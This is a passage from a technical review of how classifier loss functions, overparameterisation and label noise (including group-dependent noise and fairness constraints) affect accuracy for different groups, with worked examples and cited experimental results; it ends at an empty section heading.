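Then, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the stable feature does. On a new leftover case, the two contributions have opposite signs and the noise is equally likely to help or hurt, so accuracy in that group is at most 50%.

The proof compares the lengths of two weight vectors. Because B is large, a tiny weight on the shortcut gives all examples outside the leftover group a good margin. To raise the margins of the k leftover examples, the proof multiplies each one's noise vector by its label, sums the results, and uses a multiple of that sum as the weights on the noise features. Each leftover example's own noise vector is part of the sum, so its margin rises in proportion to d. For any other example, the sum is unrelated noise and changes the margin only in proportion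 to √(kd). When d is much larger than k, these weights therefore raise the leftover group's margins enough while keeping the other margins good. Puli and colleagues then show that any separating weight vector that relies more on the stable feature must be longer.

The theorem doesn't cover the experiment. With the constants in the proof, C1 is about 5.6 million, so a leftover group of 100 would require more than four billion features. The theorem allows fewer features than examples only if there are more than 100 million examples. Proof constants are often far larger than necessary, but here a simple calculation shows that the max-margin classifier would rely more on the stable feature than on the shortcut.

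The stable feature adds the same amount to every training margin, and the max-margin classifier combines it with the best weights on the other features. If those other weights are scaled to length 1 and γ is the smallest margin they give on their own, the classifier multiplies them by γ times the stable feature's weight. In the leftover group, the shortcut lowers their margins by some amount s. The noise can raise the group's average margin by at most 1.73, the length of its average noise vector, √(298/100). Since the average must be at least γ, s is at most 1.73 − γ. The shortcut's contribution relative to the stable feature's is γ·s, which is at most γ(1.73 − γ) and so can't exceed 0.75.

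The exact max-margin classifier would therefore be right more than half the time in the leftover group, compared with the 30% that Puli and colleagues observed. Slow convergence, or statistical skew, seems a likelier cause of that low accuracy. Starting from zero weights, the first gradient step makes the shortcut's contribution to the score 80 times as large as the stable feature's. Later, when a gradient step on a leftover example updates the weights, that example's margin rises mainly through the noise features, which account for about 298 parts of the increase, compared with 100 for a smaller shortcut weight and 1 for the stable feature. The max-margin classifier can favour the shortcut only when there are more than about four noise features per leftover example, and the theorem shows that it does when there are vastly more.

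### A squared hinge loss on new data

In *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, Shamir (2023) worked out how the max-margin classifier behaves when there are far more noise features than examples. In the simplest case, the noise vectors of different examples are exactly at right angles, so the model can use one example's noise vector to raise that example's margin without affecting any other example. This amounts to memorising the example.

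Suppose the informative features, with weights v, give example i a margin of mᵢ. If mᵢ is below 1, the noise has to supply the shortfall, 1 − mᵢ. The cheapest way to do this adds the squared shortfall, divided by the squared length of the noise vector, to the squared length of the weights. The max-margin classifier has the shortest weights overall, so it minimises

‖v‖² + sum over i of max(0, 1 − mᵢ)² / ‖noiseᵢ‖²

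The sum is a squared hinge loss in which each example has a weight of 1/‖noiseᵢ‖². With many examples, the first term becomes negligible. Shamir proves that the result also holds when the noise vectors are only nearly at right angles, provided the number of features grows sufficiently faster than the number of examples. The noise then has almost no effect on new cases, so the classifier predicts like one that minimised this squared hinge loss on the informative features alone.

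A perfect fit therefore brings back the mismatch between the surrogate loss and the error rate. In the earlier three-group example with C at K = 1.3, minimising hinge loss misclassified only C, for an error rate of 25%. Suppose every case also has a long list of noise features, the constant counts as one more weight, and the model is trained until it classifies every training example correctly. Hinge loss with a tiny penalty and cross-entropy trained to its limit then both reach the squared hinge minimiser on the informative part, f(x) = 0.78 − 0.72x. This gives A a score of 0.78, B a score of 0.07 and C a score of −0.15. B and C are both misclassified, so the error rate on new cases is 60%.

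The two-group example with one weight changes in the same way. At m = 3, both groups have perfect training accuracy once the noise features are present, but on new cases the classifier gets all of B right and all of A, 70% of people, wrong. A group's influence also depends on the length of its noise vectors. If B's were twice as long, each member of B would count only a quarter as much, and the classifier would serve A instead. Shamir's formula doesn't include the group weights from the training loss, which also shows why reweighting fails.

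Shamir regards the result as fairly good news because minimising squared hinge loss often gives a low error rate. If a linear boundary separates the correctly labelled data by a clear margin and the features are bounded, some positive rate of random label flips, which depends on the data, lets a model fit the flipped labels perfectly without harm.

### Larger models and discarded data

An overparameterised model has more parameters than it needs to fit its training data. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) examines how model size affects the worst-off group when training weights all groups equally. It uses two datasets. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the label is whether the person has blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In Waterbirds, the label is waterbird or landbird and the shortcut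 is the background. Each group is a combination of label and shortcut, such as blond men.

When training reweighted the groups, larger models had lower average test error but higher worst-group error. On CelebA, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for the best small model and at least 42.4% for models that fit the training data perfectly. Without reweighting, worst-group error was high at every model size. This suggests that larger models did worse on the worst group largely because a perfect fit cancelled the benefit of the group weights.

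Sagawa and colleagues explain which feature a model uses by how many training examples it would still have to memorise. A model that uses the shortcut must memorise only the minority, while one that uses a noisy stable feature must memorise a fixed fraction of all examples. When the minority is small enough, using the shortcut takes a smaller weight norm, so the max-margin classifier uses it. They prove this for a linear model in which the minority is at most 1 in 2,001 examples. Worst-group error is at least two thirds when there are enough noise features, but reweighted training on a large sample keeps it below a quarter when there are none.

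Their simulations show the same pattern with a 10% minority. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large models levelled off at around 55%. When the groups were equal in size, or when the shortcut carried no information, larger models did better even on the worst group.

The stable feature is noisy in both these simulations and the theorem, so even the classifier with the fewest errors in the population would use the shortcut. Part of the minority's disadvantage therefore comes from a trade-off between groups and would exist under the zero-one loss too. The example of Puli and colleagues rules out this cause because its stable feature predicts the label perfectly.

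Undersampling, which discards majority examples until all groups are the same size, worked much better than reweighting. A large network trained this way on 3.4% of the CelebA data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the small reweighted network, and their average errors were almost equal. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) also describes undersampling as effective in large models and upweighting as often ineffective. Discarding examples removes terms from the sum in Shamir's formula, while reweighting leaves the sum unchanged.

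Another explanation depends on how far each group's data spread. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that the max-margin boundary depends only on the outermost examples of each class. Suppose one class has 10,000 examples and the other 100, with a single feature that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in each class. On average, the example nearest the other class is about 3.9 from the mean in the larger class and about 2.5 in the smaller one. The boundary lies midway between these two examples, so it is about 0.7 closer to the smaller class than it would be if the classes were the same size. With uniform data, both classes reach almost equally far, and the boundary barely moves.

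For groups within classes, the imbalance changes the direction of the boundary. Suppose the majority's examples reach further from their centre than the minority's do, by more than the distance between the two centres. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier then tends to the one that would be ideal if the minority did not exist, and that discarding majority data lowers worst-group error with high probability. If the difference in reach vanishes, the classifier tends to use only the stable feature, so the imbalance needs no correction. They use the term "heavy tails", but these theorems compare Gaussian-type tails, which statisticians usually call light, with distributions that have no tails.

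They also fine-tuned a network on the same two image datasets, then refitted its last layer on balanced data.

| Dataset | Training data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | All | 89% | 63% |
| Waterbirds | Balanced last layer | 93% | 88% |
| CelebA | All | 95% | 36% |
| CelebA | Balanced last layer | 91% | 83% |

Chaudhuri and colleagues found similar gains when they reduced the network's output to its four main components. This suggests that the benefit of balancing does not depend on huge numbers of noise features, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation. The evidence for tails is weaker, since they show only that the main components do not look uniform. They also note that Nagarajan and colleagues' lower bound on the shortcut's weight leaves open which distributions make the bound positive. Chaudhuri and colleagues' own theorems partly answer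 that question.

Discarding data can also make things worse. In the two-group example with noise features, the classifier switches from serving A to serving B when m passes 7/3. Balancing the groups lowers that threshold to 1, so at m = 2 it would cause the switch. Discarding majority examples helps a small group that is poorly served, but here B would gain at the expense of a majority that had been classified correctly.

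### Deep networks and other optimisers

Most of the theorems concern linear models. *Position* (2026) reports that in 2020 Lyu and Li extended the max-margin result to a broad family of deep networks, and that they observed margins still growing on digit and photograph datasets after training error reached zero. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) extends the analysis of shortcuts to a standard non-linear task, in which the label depends on whether two features agree. It analyzes training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

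The optimiser can change the outcome for a group even if the loss function stays the same. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compared SGD with Adam, a popular method that adapts the step size for each weight. On several datasets with shortcuts, Adam gave significantly better worst-group accuracy and slightly better average accuracy. There is not yet a simple theoretical explanation for the difference. Soudry and colleagues say that Adam changes the classifier that training approaches, whereas Puli and colleagues cite later proofs that Adam also tends towards a max-margin solution.

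Training settings matter too. Puli and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA varied by more than 20 percentage points with the learning rate and the strength of the penalty on the weights. Their best cross-entropy model came from epoch 13, when the loss was still about 0.4 in both groups, far from a perfect fit. (They also designed losses that discourage large margins.)

Equal training accuracy does not guarantee equal test accuracy, even without a shortcut or an imbalance. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, trained a ResNet on two equally sized groups of photographs. In the easy group, the network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and in the hard group, medium-sized mammals from carnivores. It reached 100% training accuracy on both groups but was less accurate on new images from the hard one. Some gap was expected,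 since a network trained only on the hard group also did worse. But across their experiments, training one network on both groups could produce a wider gap than training a separate network on each. How much wider depended on the architecture, the number of parameters and the length of training.

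## Which group pays for wrong labels?

Wrong labels usually reduce accuracy in the group that has them, but they can also reduce it in a group whose labels are all correct. If annotators miss some positives in one group, even a flexible model that makes the fewest possible mistakes on the recorded labels will miss that group's borderline positives. With a linear model and a surrogate loss, a small share of wrong labels can make a group lose all of its accuracy, even if every label is equally likely to be wrong.

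### When annotators miss positives

Suppose that annotators record a true positive as −1 with probability ρ₊ and a true negative as +1 with probability ρ₋, whatever the features. Among the cases with the same features, let η be the share whose true label is +1. The share with a recorded label of +1 is then

(1 − ρ₊)·η + ρ₋·(1 − η) = ρ₋ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)·η

The rule with the fewest mistakes on the recorded labels predicts +1 when this share is above ½. If ρ₊ and ρ₋ add up to less than 1, that means predicting +1 when

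η > (½ − ρ₋)/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

With symmetric noise, the threshold is always ½, so the rule stays the same. With ρ₊ = 0.2 and ρ₋ = 0, the threshold rises to 0.625.

Suppose a classifier is trained on diagnoses from doctors who miss a fifth of the cases of a disease in women but none in men. Suppose also that the features include sex and that the model class contains every function of the features. The missed cases change the prediction from "disease" to "healthy" for women whose probability of having the disease is between 50% and 62.5%. For a woman at 60%, the chance of a wrong prediction rises from 40% to 60%. Nobody else's prediction changes. Hinge loss, cross-entropy and zero-one loss all lead to this rule, and more data from the same doctors would not change it.

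The harm depends on how many women fall into that band. If the features determine every diagnosis, wrong labels do no harm until ρ₊ reaches ½, when the threshold is 1 and the model misses every case. In practice, doctors probably miss unclear cases more often than clear ones, which increases the harm. If 55% of the patients with certain features have the disease, missing a tenth of those cases is enough to reverse the prediction.

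When the features do not reveal sex, errors in the women's labels also harm men. Suppose that half the patients at each x are women and that men and women with the same features have the same risk. The doctors then miss a tenth of the cases at each x, and the threshold is 0.556 for everyone. Men whose risk is between 50% and 55.6% therefore no longer get the correct prediction.

Anyone who knows the flip rates can undo this damage by moving the cut-off. A true probability of ½ corresponds to a recorded share of (1 − ρ₊ + ρ₋)/2, which is 0.4 for the women in this example, so the model should predict the disease in a woman when it gives her a probability above 40%. Counting each recorded positive among women 1.5 times in training has the same effect. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, proves that logistic regression and support vector machines with weights of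 this kind tolerate label-dependent noise, and reports over 88% accuracy on an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. The paper's flip rates depend on the label but not on the group. In this example, using the 40% cut-off for men as well would give a false alarm to most men with a risk between 40% and 50%.

### Mislabelling one of two groups

A surrogate loss can make a restricted model far more sensitive to wrong labels. In the earlier one-weight example, group A is 70% of people (x = 1, label +1), group B is 30% (x = m, label −1), and the classifier must misclassify one group. At m = 2 with correct labels, hinge loss, cross-entropy and the zero-one loss all produce a classifier that gets A right. The surrogates favour A because its share times its feature value is 0.7, compared with 0.6 for B.

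If annotators flip a share ρ of A's labels, the flipped cases pull the weight the other way. A's pull falls to 0.7·(1 − 2ρ), which drops below 0.6 once ρ exceeds about 7%, and the classifier then gets all of A wrong. Minimising mistakes on the recorded labels tolerates many more flipped labels. A classifier that serves A has a recorded error rate of 0.3 + 0.7ρ, and one that serves B has a rate of 0.7·(1 − ρ), so the choice changes only when ρ exceeds about 29%.

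| Labels flipped | A's pull | B's pull | Surrogate serves | Fewest recorded mistakes serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.60 | A | A |
| 10% of A | 0.56 | 0.60 | B | A |
| 30% of A | 0.28 | 0.60 | B | B |
| 10% of everyone | 0.56 | 0.48 | A | A |
| 30% of everyone | 0.28 | 0.24 | A | A |

Equal noise in both groups shrinks both pulls by the same factor, so it changes neither choice at any rate below 50%.

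Wrong labels can also make the classifier more accurate. At m = 3, the surrogates serve B, although the classifier with the fewest errors serves A. Flipping more than 11% of B's labels lowers B's pull from 0.9 to below 0.7, so the surrogates serve A instead. The true error rate then falls from 70% to 30% because the wrong labels happen to offset the surrogate-loss mismatch.

### How symmetric noise can hurt one group

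Under the zero-one loss, symmetric noise does not change which classifier is best in any model class. A correct prediction disagrees with the recorded label with probability ρ, and a wrong one with probability 1 − ρ. The recorded error rate is therefore ρ plus (1 − 2ρ) times the true error rate, so both rates rank classifiers in the same order.

Convex surrogates have no such protection when the model is linear. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this with a dataset of just four examples, all with the label +1:

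- one at (1, 0)
- one at (γ, 5γ), which they call the "puller"
- two at (γ, −γ), which they call the "penalizers"

Here γ is a small positive number. The weights (1, 0) classify all four points correctly. The theorem covers cross-entropy and every other convex, non-increasing loss that has a continuous slope, is decreasing at zero and tends to zero for large margins. For any such loss and any symmetric noise rate between 0 and 50%, some value of γ makes the weights that minimise the loss misclassify both penalizers, which are half the data.

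With γ = 0.02 and 10% noise, minimising cross-entropy gives weights of about (2.45, 9.3). The theorem does not cover hinge loss, because its slope jumps at margin 1, but a direct calculation gives weights of (1, 9.8), which fail in the same way.

| Example | Copies | Score with cross-entropy | Score with hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2.45 | 1 |
| (0.02, 0.10) | 1 | 0.98 | 1 |
| (0.02, −0.02) | 2 | −0.14 | −0.18 |

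The penalizers are classified correctly only if the first weight is larger than the second. The puller raises the second weight despite the two penalizers, because its value on the second feature is five times as large as theirs in magnitude. Without wrong labels, this does no lasting harm, because the first weight can keep growing until every example is classified correctly.

With noise, a tenth of the copies of (1, 0) are labelled −1, and their loss rises with the first weight. Under cross-entropy, the first weight would have to exceed about 8.7 to classify the penalizers correctly, and each mislabelled copy would then have a loss of about 8.7. The first weight therefore stays close to 2.2, the log-odds of a label that is right 90% of the time. The noise rate is the same for all examples, but only the penalizers need a large first weight.

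An intercept would solve this version because every label is +1. As in the earlier two-group example, the intercept no longer helps if we negate both the features and the label in half the copies of each example. The three groups then each contain both labels and have the same noise rate, but accuracy is 0% in one group and 100% in the other two.

At γ = 0.02, cross-entropy fails above a noise rate of about 2.3% and hinge loss above about 4.4%. At 3% noise, hinge loss therefore classifies everyone correctly, while cross-entropy misclassifies half of them. Lower noise rates can cause the same failure if γ is smaller.

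Long and Servedio studied boosting, which builds a weighted vote of simple rules by adjusting one weight at a time. Stopping early doesn't prevent the failure, because they rotate the data so that the bad minimiser lies along one axis, where boosting can reach it in the first round. Limiting the total size of the weights doesn't prevent it either, if the limit is chosen before seeing the data. For that proof they use different data, with features so small that the loss is almost a straight line, and the limited model would fail on those data even without noise.

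Another set of experiments used 21 yes/no features and 100 datasets of 4,000 examples, with 10% noise. A simple majority vote of the features gives every example its true label. Even so, after 100 rounds AdaBoost, which minimises exponential loss, had an average training error of 33%, and LogitBoost, which minimises cross-entropy, had an average of 30%.

The size of the failure depends on how far apart the classes are. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014), in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*, repeated the experiment with 1,600 training examples and measured errors on the true labels of new cases. At 10% noise, their version of LogitBoost had an error rate of 22%, compared with 1% or less for two boosters with non-convex losses, which stop trying to fit examples that seem very unlikely to be classified correctly. When they widened the separation, LogitBoost's error rate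 fell to almost zero at 10% noise but was still 11% at 30% noise.

### Is convexity or the linear model to blame?

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the linear model causes the failure in Long and Servedio's theorem, which many researchers had blamed on convex losses. They designed a boosting algorithm that minimises the same kinds of losses but can also build other models, including decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. On Long and Servedio's noisy data, the algorithm fails with linear models but reaches the best possible classifier with trees and nearest neighbours.

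A decision tree sorts cases into separate leaves and gives each leaf its own score. If a share p of the cases in a leaf are truly positive, the share recorded as positive under symmetric noise is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)·p. This is on the same side of ½ as p, so symmetric noise doesn't change any leaf's prediction. In a linear model, by contrast, the scores of (1, 0) and the penalizers depend on the same weight.

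The experiment is an easy test for a tree, since all four examples have the label +1 and a single leaf classifies them all correctly. The argument about leaves is more general, but it assumes that the tree is trained on the whole population. With a finite sample, a leaf that contains only a few members of a small group may have mostly wrong labels by chance.

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Long and Servedio note that their proof uses linear models to force a choice between many errors with small losses and a few with large losses. They also cite boosting methods that build a different kind of model and tolerate the noise. Mansour and colleagues extend the negative result for linear models to losses that treat the two labels differently. In 2022 they warned against blaming the model alone, but in the published version, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex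 Potential Boosters* (2023), they conclude that neither the loss nor the algorithm is to blame.

The failure occurs only when a convex loss is combined with a restricted model. Keeping the linear model but minimising the zero-one loss would also get all four examples right, if the computation were feasible. When people need a linear model for other reasons, it makes sense to treat the loss as the problem. A richer model does not correct for asymmetric noise, because the 0.625 threshold in the hospital example applies even when the model class contains every function.

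### A convex loss that symmetric noise cannot affect

Symmetric noise makes no difference to one convex loss, even with linear models. This is the unhinged loss, 1 − margin, which appeared earlier as the limit of strong regularisation. With noise at rate ρ, its expected value is 1 − (1 − 2ρ)·margin. If the length of the weights is limited, the same weights minimise the loss with and without noise, so no group's predictions change. Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the loss for this reason in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, and proved that it is the only convex loss with a stronger form of this robustness.

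The minimiser of the unhinged loss correctly classifies all four examples in Long and Servedio's original data at any noise rate below 50%. It points along the average of label times features, which for γ = 0.02 is the direction (1.06, 0.06).

Long and Servedio replied in *The perils of being unhinged* with new data on which the unhinged loss fails. All labels are again +1, with a quarter of the cases at (1, 0), a quarter at (γ, √(1 − γ²)) and half at (γ, −2γ). For γ = 0.05, the average of the cases is (0.29, 0.20), which gives the classifier its weights. A case in the last group then scores 0.05 × 0.29 − 0.10 × 0.20, or about −0.006, so half the population gets the wrong label although every recorded label is correct. The weights (1, 0) would have classified everyone correctly, as would minimising ordinary cross-entropy on the same labels.

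The unhinged loss is thus robust only in the sense that noise doesn't make its results worse than they already were. The misclassified group has small feature values, so the other cases dominate the average. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data. Its robustness also doesn't extend to noise that differs between groups. In the one-weight example at m = 2, it misclassifies A at the same 7% noise rate as the other surrogates.

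### Asking several annotators

Another option is to reduce the noise before training, by collecting several labels for each case and training on the majority vote. Cheng and Duchi (2026) study this method in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*. They prove that with only one label per case, for any convex surrogate, there are noisy data on which the best possible classifier is linear, but the linear classifier that minimises the surrogate points almost at a right angle to it. With majority votes, the surrogate's minimiser approaches the best classifier as the number of labels per case grows.

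In Long and Servedio's example with γ = 0.02 and 10% noise, a majority vote among three independent annotators is wrong 2.8% of the time. At that rate, hinge loss classifies everyone correctly but cross-entropy does not. With five annotators, the vote is wrong 0.9% of the time, and both losses classify everyone correctly.

Majority voting depends on annotators making independent mistakes. If they all overlook the same symptom in women, adding annotators changes nothing. Voting can also make independent mistakes more common. If each annotator mislabels 55% of a group's positives, a vote of three mislabels 57%. Majority voting is therefore much better at correcting careless mistakes than prejudiced ones.

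### Correcting the loss for each group

Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a correction to the loss itself, and Wang, Liu and Levy (2021), in *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, extended it to flip rates that differ between groups. Write ℓ(s, y) for the loss of score s when the label is y, and Δ for 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ in the person's group. The corrected losses are

- for a recorded +1: [(1 − ρ₋)·ℓ(s, +1) − ρ₊·ℓ(s, −1)]/Δ
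- for a recorded −1: [(1 − ρ₊)·ℓ(s, −1) − ρ₋·ℓ(s, +1)]/Δ

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on the true label. For the women in the hospital example, a recorded positive has a loss of 1.25·ℓ(s, +1) − 0.25·ℓ(s, −1), and a recorded negative keeps its ordinary loss, ℓ(s, −1). A woman with the disease is recorded as positive 80% of the time, so her expected loss is 0.8·[1.25·ℓ(s, +1) − 0.25·ℓ(s, −1)] + 0.2·ℓ(s, −1), which equals ℓ(s, +1).

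This correction removes the effect of the wrong labels but not the effect of the surrogate loss. In the one-weight example at m = 2, it makes the classifier serve A again. At m = 3 with 15% of B's labels flipped, the classifier trained on the uncorrected loss happens to serve A, with a true error rate of 30%. Correcting the loss makes it serve B, as it does when trained on true labels, and the error rate rises to 70%.

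The correction also makes training less stable, especially for the group with the most noise. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues flipped 35% of men's negative labels and 55% of their positive ones, so Δ is only 0.1. Under the corrected zero-one loss, a man's recorded +1 then counts as much as 12 clean labels in favour of predicting +1, and a recorded −1 counts as much as 8 against. These weights give the right answer on average, but a few unusual cases can swing the result in a small sample. A model flexible enough to memorise its training labels can also push the negative terms in the corrected loss down without limit.

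The flip rates also have to be estimated, because the recorded shares alone don't determine them. If 30% of a group have a recorded +1, the true share may be 30% with no errors, or 37.5% with a fifth of the positives missed. Wang and colleagues estimate the rates from a first model's predictions, by counting the cases in which a confident prediction differs from the recorded label. This works poorly if the first model has learned the annotators' bias.

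They also propose a second method that needs only Δ for each group. It takes each person's loss and subtracts the loss for a randomly paired score and label from the same group, which removes the reward for predicting the more common label. When both labels are equally common in each group and the loss is zero-one, noise multiplies this difference by Δ, so dividing by Δ restores each group's proper influence.

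### Equal error rates on unequal labels

Some practitioners add a fairness constraint to training, such as equal true positive rates, which requires the classifier to find the same share of the positives in each group. When label error rates differ between groups, this constraint can hurt the group whose labels are correct.

Suppose two groups each have as many positives as negatives, and a classifier flags 90% of the positives and 10% of the negatives in both. If 30% of one group's labels are wrong, 30% of its recorded positives are really negatives. Its measured true positive rate is then 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%, compared with 90% for the other group, so the classifier appears unfair even though it treats both groups equally. Wang and colleagues prove that, in this situation, a classifier whose measured rates are equal across the groups must flag positives and negatives at the same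 rate, which makes it useless.

One experiment with the Adult census data flipped 30% of the women's labels and left the men's alone. Requiring equal true positive rates lowered accuracy among women from 91.6% to 88.3%. Among men, whose labels were all correct, accuracy fell from 80.4% to 73.0%, and the false positive rate rose from 47% to 84%.

Wang and colleagues therefore correct the constraints as well as the loss, but their formula for correcting the constraints assumes that once the recorded label is known, the true label gives no further information about the prediction. This holds for a model that has memorised its recorded labels, but not for an accurate one. With 30% symmetric noise and equally common labels, a perfect classifier has a measured true positive rate of 70% and a measured false positive rate of 30%. The formula converts these to a true positive rate of 58%, when the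 correct figure is 100%. The corrected loss doesn't depend on this assumption.

In their main experiments, they trained logistic regression with equal true and false positive rates across groups, using five runs per dataset. They added noise only to the training labels. In the Adult data, they flipped 45% of women's negative labels and 15% of their positive ones, and flipped men's labels at the rates given above. This is a severe test because, among men with any given features, fewer than half have a recorded +1, so the rule with the fewest recorded mistakes gives every man −1. Each cell below shows overall accuracy, then the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rate, in percentage points.

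| Dataset | Correct labels | Noisy labels, no correction | Corrected, true flip rates | Corrected, estimated flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 2 groups | 83.8% / 0.5 | 76.1% / 8.4 | 81.2% / 1.5 | 76.0% / 1.4 |
| COMPAS arrests, 4 groups | 66.0% / 5.9 | 53.7% / 12.9 | 65.7% / 0.9 | 58.8% / 2.5 |
| COMPAS violent crime, 4 groups | 60.2% / 0.4 | 52.2% / 7.2 | 53.1% / 4.8 | 55.4% / 7.8 |
| German Credit, 2 groups | 74.5% / 0.7 | 70.5% / 2.7 | 68.5% / 11.8 | 71.5% / 11.1 |
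| Law school, 2 groups | 90.7% / 0.6 | 90.2% / 2.7 | 90.3% / 0.4 | 89.9% / 2.0 |

With the true flip rates, the correction recovers most of the lost accuracy on Adult and nearly all of it on COMPAS arrests. With estimated rates, the gap between groups on Adult is still small, but accuracy is no better than without correction. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 people, the correction widens the gap to more than 11 points, as expected from a method that magnifies chance variation. When no noise is added to the Adult data, applying the correction with estimated rates lowers accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0%.

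The second method had smaller gaps on most datasets. On German Credit its gap was zero and its accuracy was 70.0%, which a classifier would match by giving everyone the more common label. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that either group is well served. The main results don't include accuracy by group, and all the models minimise logistic loss, so the results can't show whether another surrogate loss would have changed which group wrong labels harm more.

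### Worst-group accuracy in recent experiments

Studies of image classifiers measure accuracy by group more directly. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, added noise to Waterbirds and CelebA, the two shortcut datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used. They compared four methods designed to protect the worst-off group:

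- Group DRO, which concentrates training on the groups with the highest loss
- AFR, which refits the last layer of a network with more weight on high-loss examples
- KNN-RAD, which first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours
- POTER, their own method, which gives more weight to examples that resemble a small, correctly labelled reference set drawn mainly from minority groups

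The table shows worst-group accuracy with and without symmetric noise.

| Method | Waterbirds, no added noise | Waterbirds, 30% noise | CelebA, no added noise | CelebA, 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% | 52.2% | 89.3% | 54.8% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 52.9% | 80.9% | 58.8% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 68.9% | 83.9% | 70.2% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 85.3% | 90.4% | 78.2% |

Group DRO and AFR use high loss to identify neglected examples. A waterbird photographed on land has a high loss because the model relies on the background, but a mislabelled landbird also has a high loss. When some labels are wrong, these methods therefore give extra weight to mislabelled examples as well as to the minority. A method that protects small groups when labels are clean can lose most of its benefit at noise rates that would leave the best classifier unchanged.

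Jo and colleagues then flipped labels only in the minority groups. On Waterbirds, KNN-RAD had a worst-group accuracy of 88.1% when 10% of those groups' labels were wrong, but only 7.5% when 60% were. The drop on CelebA was smaller, from 79.4% to 63.7%. The large drop on Waterbirds makes sense because once more than half of a group's labels are wrong, the rule that best fits them predicts the wrong class. Most of an example's neighbours then have wrong labels, so comparing the example with them reinforces the error.

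At 60% label noise, POTER had a worst-group accuracy of 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. This was possible because its reference set has correct labels and records each example's group. Without such information, no method could distinguish a group with 60% wrong labels from one with the opposite true labels and 40% wrong labels.

Other recent work also relies on a trusted source. In the experiments reported in *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), corrupting up to 40% of the labels in a held-out set lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly, and the method gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero. These results support spending a limited labelling budget on the quality of the target set that guides the weights. *GFLC* (2025), which proposes a way to correct group-dependent label errors, describes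 an earlier medical approach in which an expert checks a small subset of the labels, for instance by reading patients' charts.

If one group has reliable labels, those labels can serve as the reference for another group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) applies this idea to models that outline objects in images, where annotators may draw systematically wrong outlines for one subgroup. With the corruption parameter at 100%, the overlap between predicted and true regions differed by 21.0% between subgroups. Fairness constraints and standard methods for noisy labels failed to close this gap. The best remedy was to give the model the subgroup as an input during training, then run it as if every new case belonged to the group with cleaner labels. This cut the gap to 8.9%. The approach is reasonable when the groups differ mainly in how people labelled them, but if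 the objects themselves look different, it could impose one group's pattern on the other.

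## Does changing the shape of the loss change group accuracy on real data?

On three standard benchmarks, replacing cross-entropy with a loss that discourages large margins raised worst-group accuracy by 5 to 19 percentage points. Other replacements, such as focal loss, brought no gain on average. Results also depend heavily on how researchers tune their models. These experiments are weak evidence about surrogate-loss mismatch because they use flexible neural networks. Measuring the mismatch requires a classifier that makes the fewest possible mistakes. He and Little computed such classifiers for small datasets but reported only overall accuracy.

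### Losses that discourage large margins

Cross-entropy pushes training towards the max-margin classifier, which Puli and colleagues blame for the use of shortcuts. In 2023 they therefore proposed margin-control losses, which fall until the margin reaches a target and then rise again. One of these, the σ-damped loss, applies cross-entropy to a shrunken margin:

ln(1 + e^(−d)), where d = margin·(1 − σ(margin/T))

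Here σ(z) is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and T is a positive number the user chooses. As the margin grows, the factor 1 − σ(margin/T) shrinks towards zero. The damped margin d peaks at 0.278T, when the real margin is 1.278T, and then falls towards zero. With T = 1, the losses are as follows.

| Margin | Cross-entropy | σ-damped loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.12 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.28 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
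| 3 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.69 |

The total loss is lowest when every example has a margin of 1.28. A model that relies on a shortcut can't easily achieve this, because its margins are larger where the shortcut holds than where it fails. A model that relies on the stable feature gives every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that, in their linear setup with fewer features than training examples, only the classifier that uses the stable feature alone has equal margins. Equal margins require the weights to satisfy one equation per example, and random noise features can't satisfy them all when there are more equations than weights. In their experiment with this setup, the σ-damped loss raised test accuracy from below 40% to nearly 100%.

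They also tested three other losses of this kind:

- σ-stitch, which follows cross-entropy up to a chosen margin and then mirrors it
- marg-log, which adds a penalty of λ·ln(1 + score²) to cross-entropy
- spectral decoupling, an earlier method that adds λ·score²

Margin control does not remove surrogate-loss mismatch. In the earlier example with two groups and one weight, at m = 3, the σ-damped loss with T = 1 has its minimum at a weight of about −0.05. The classifier still serves group B at the expense of the larger group A, because the group it serves again depends on each group's share multiplied by its feature magnitude.

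### Results on three benchmarks

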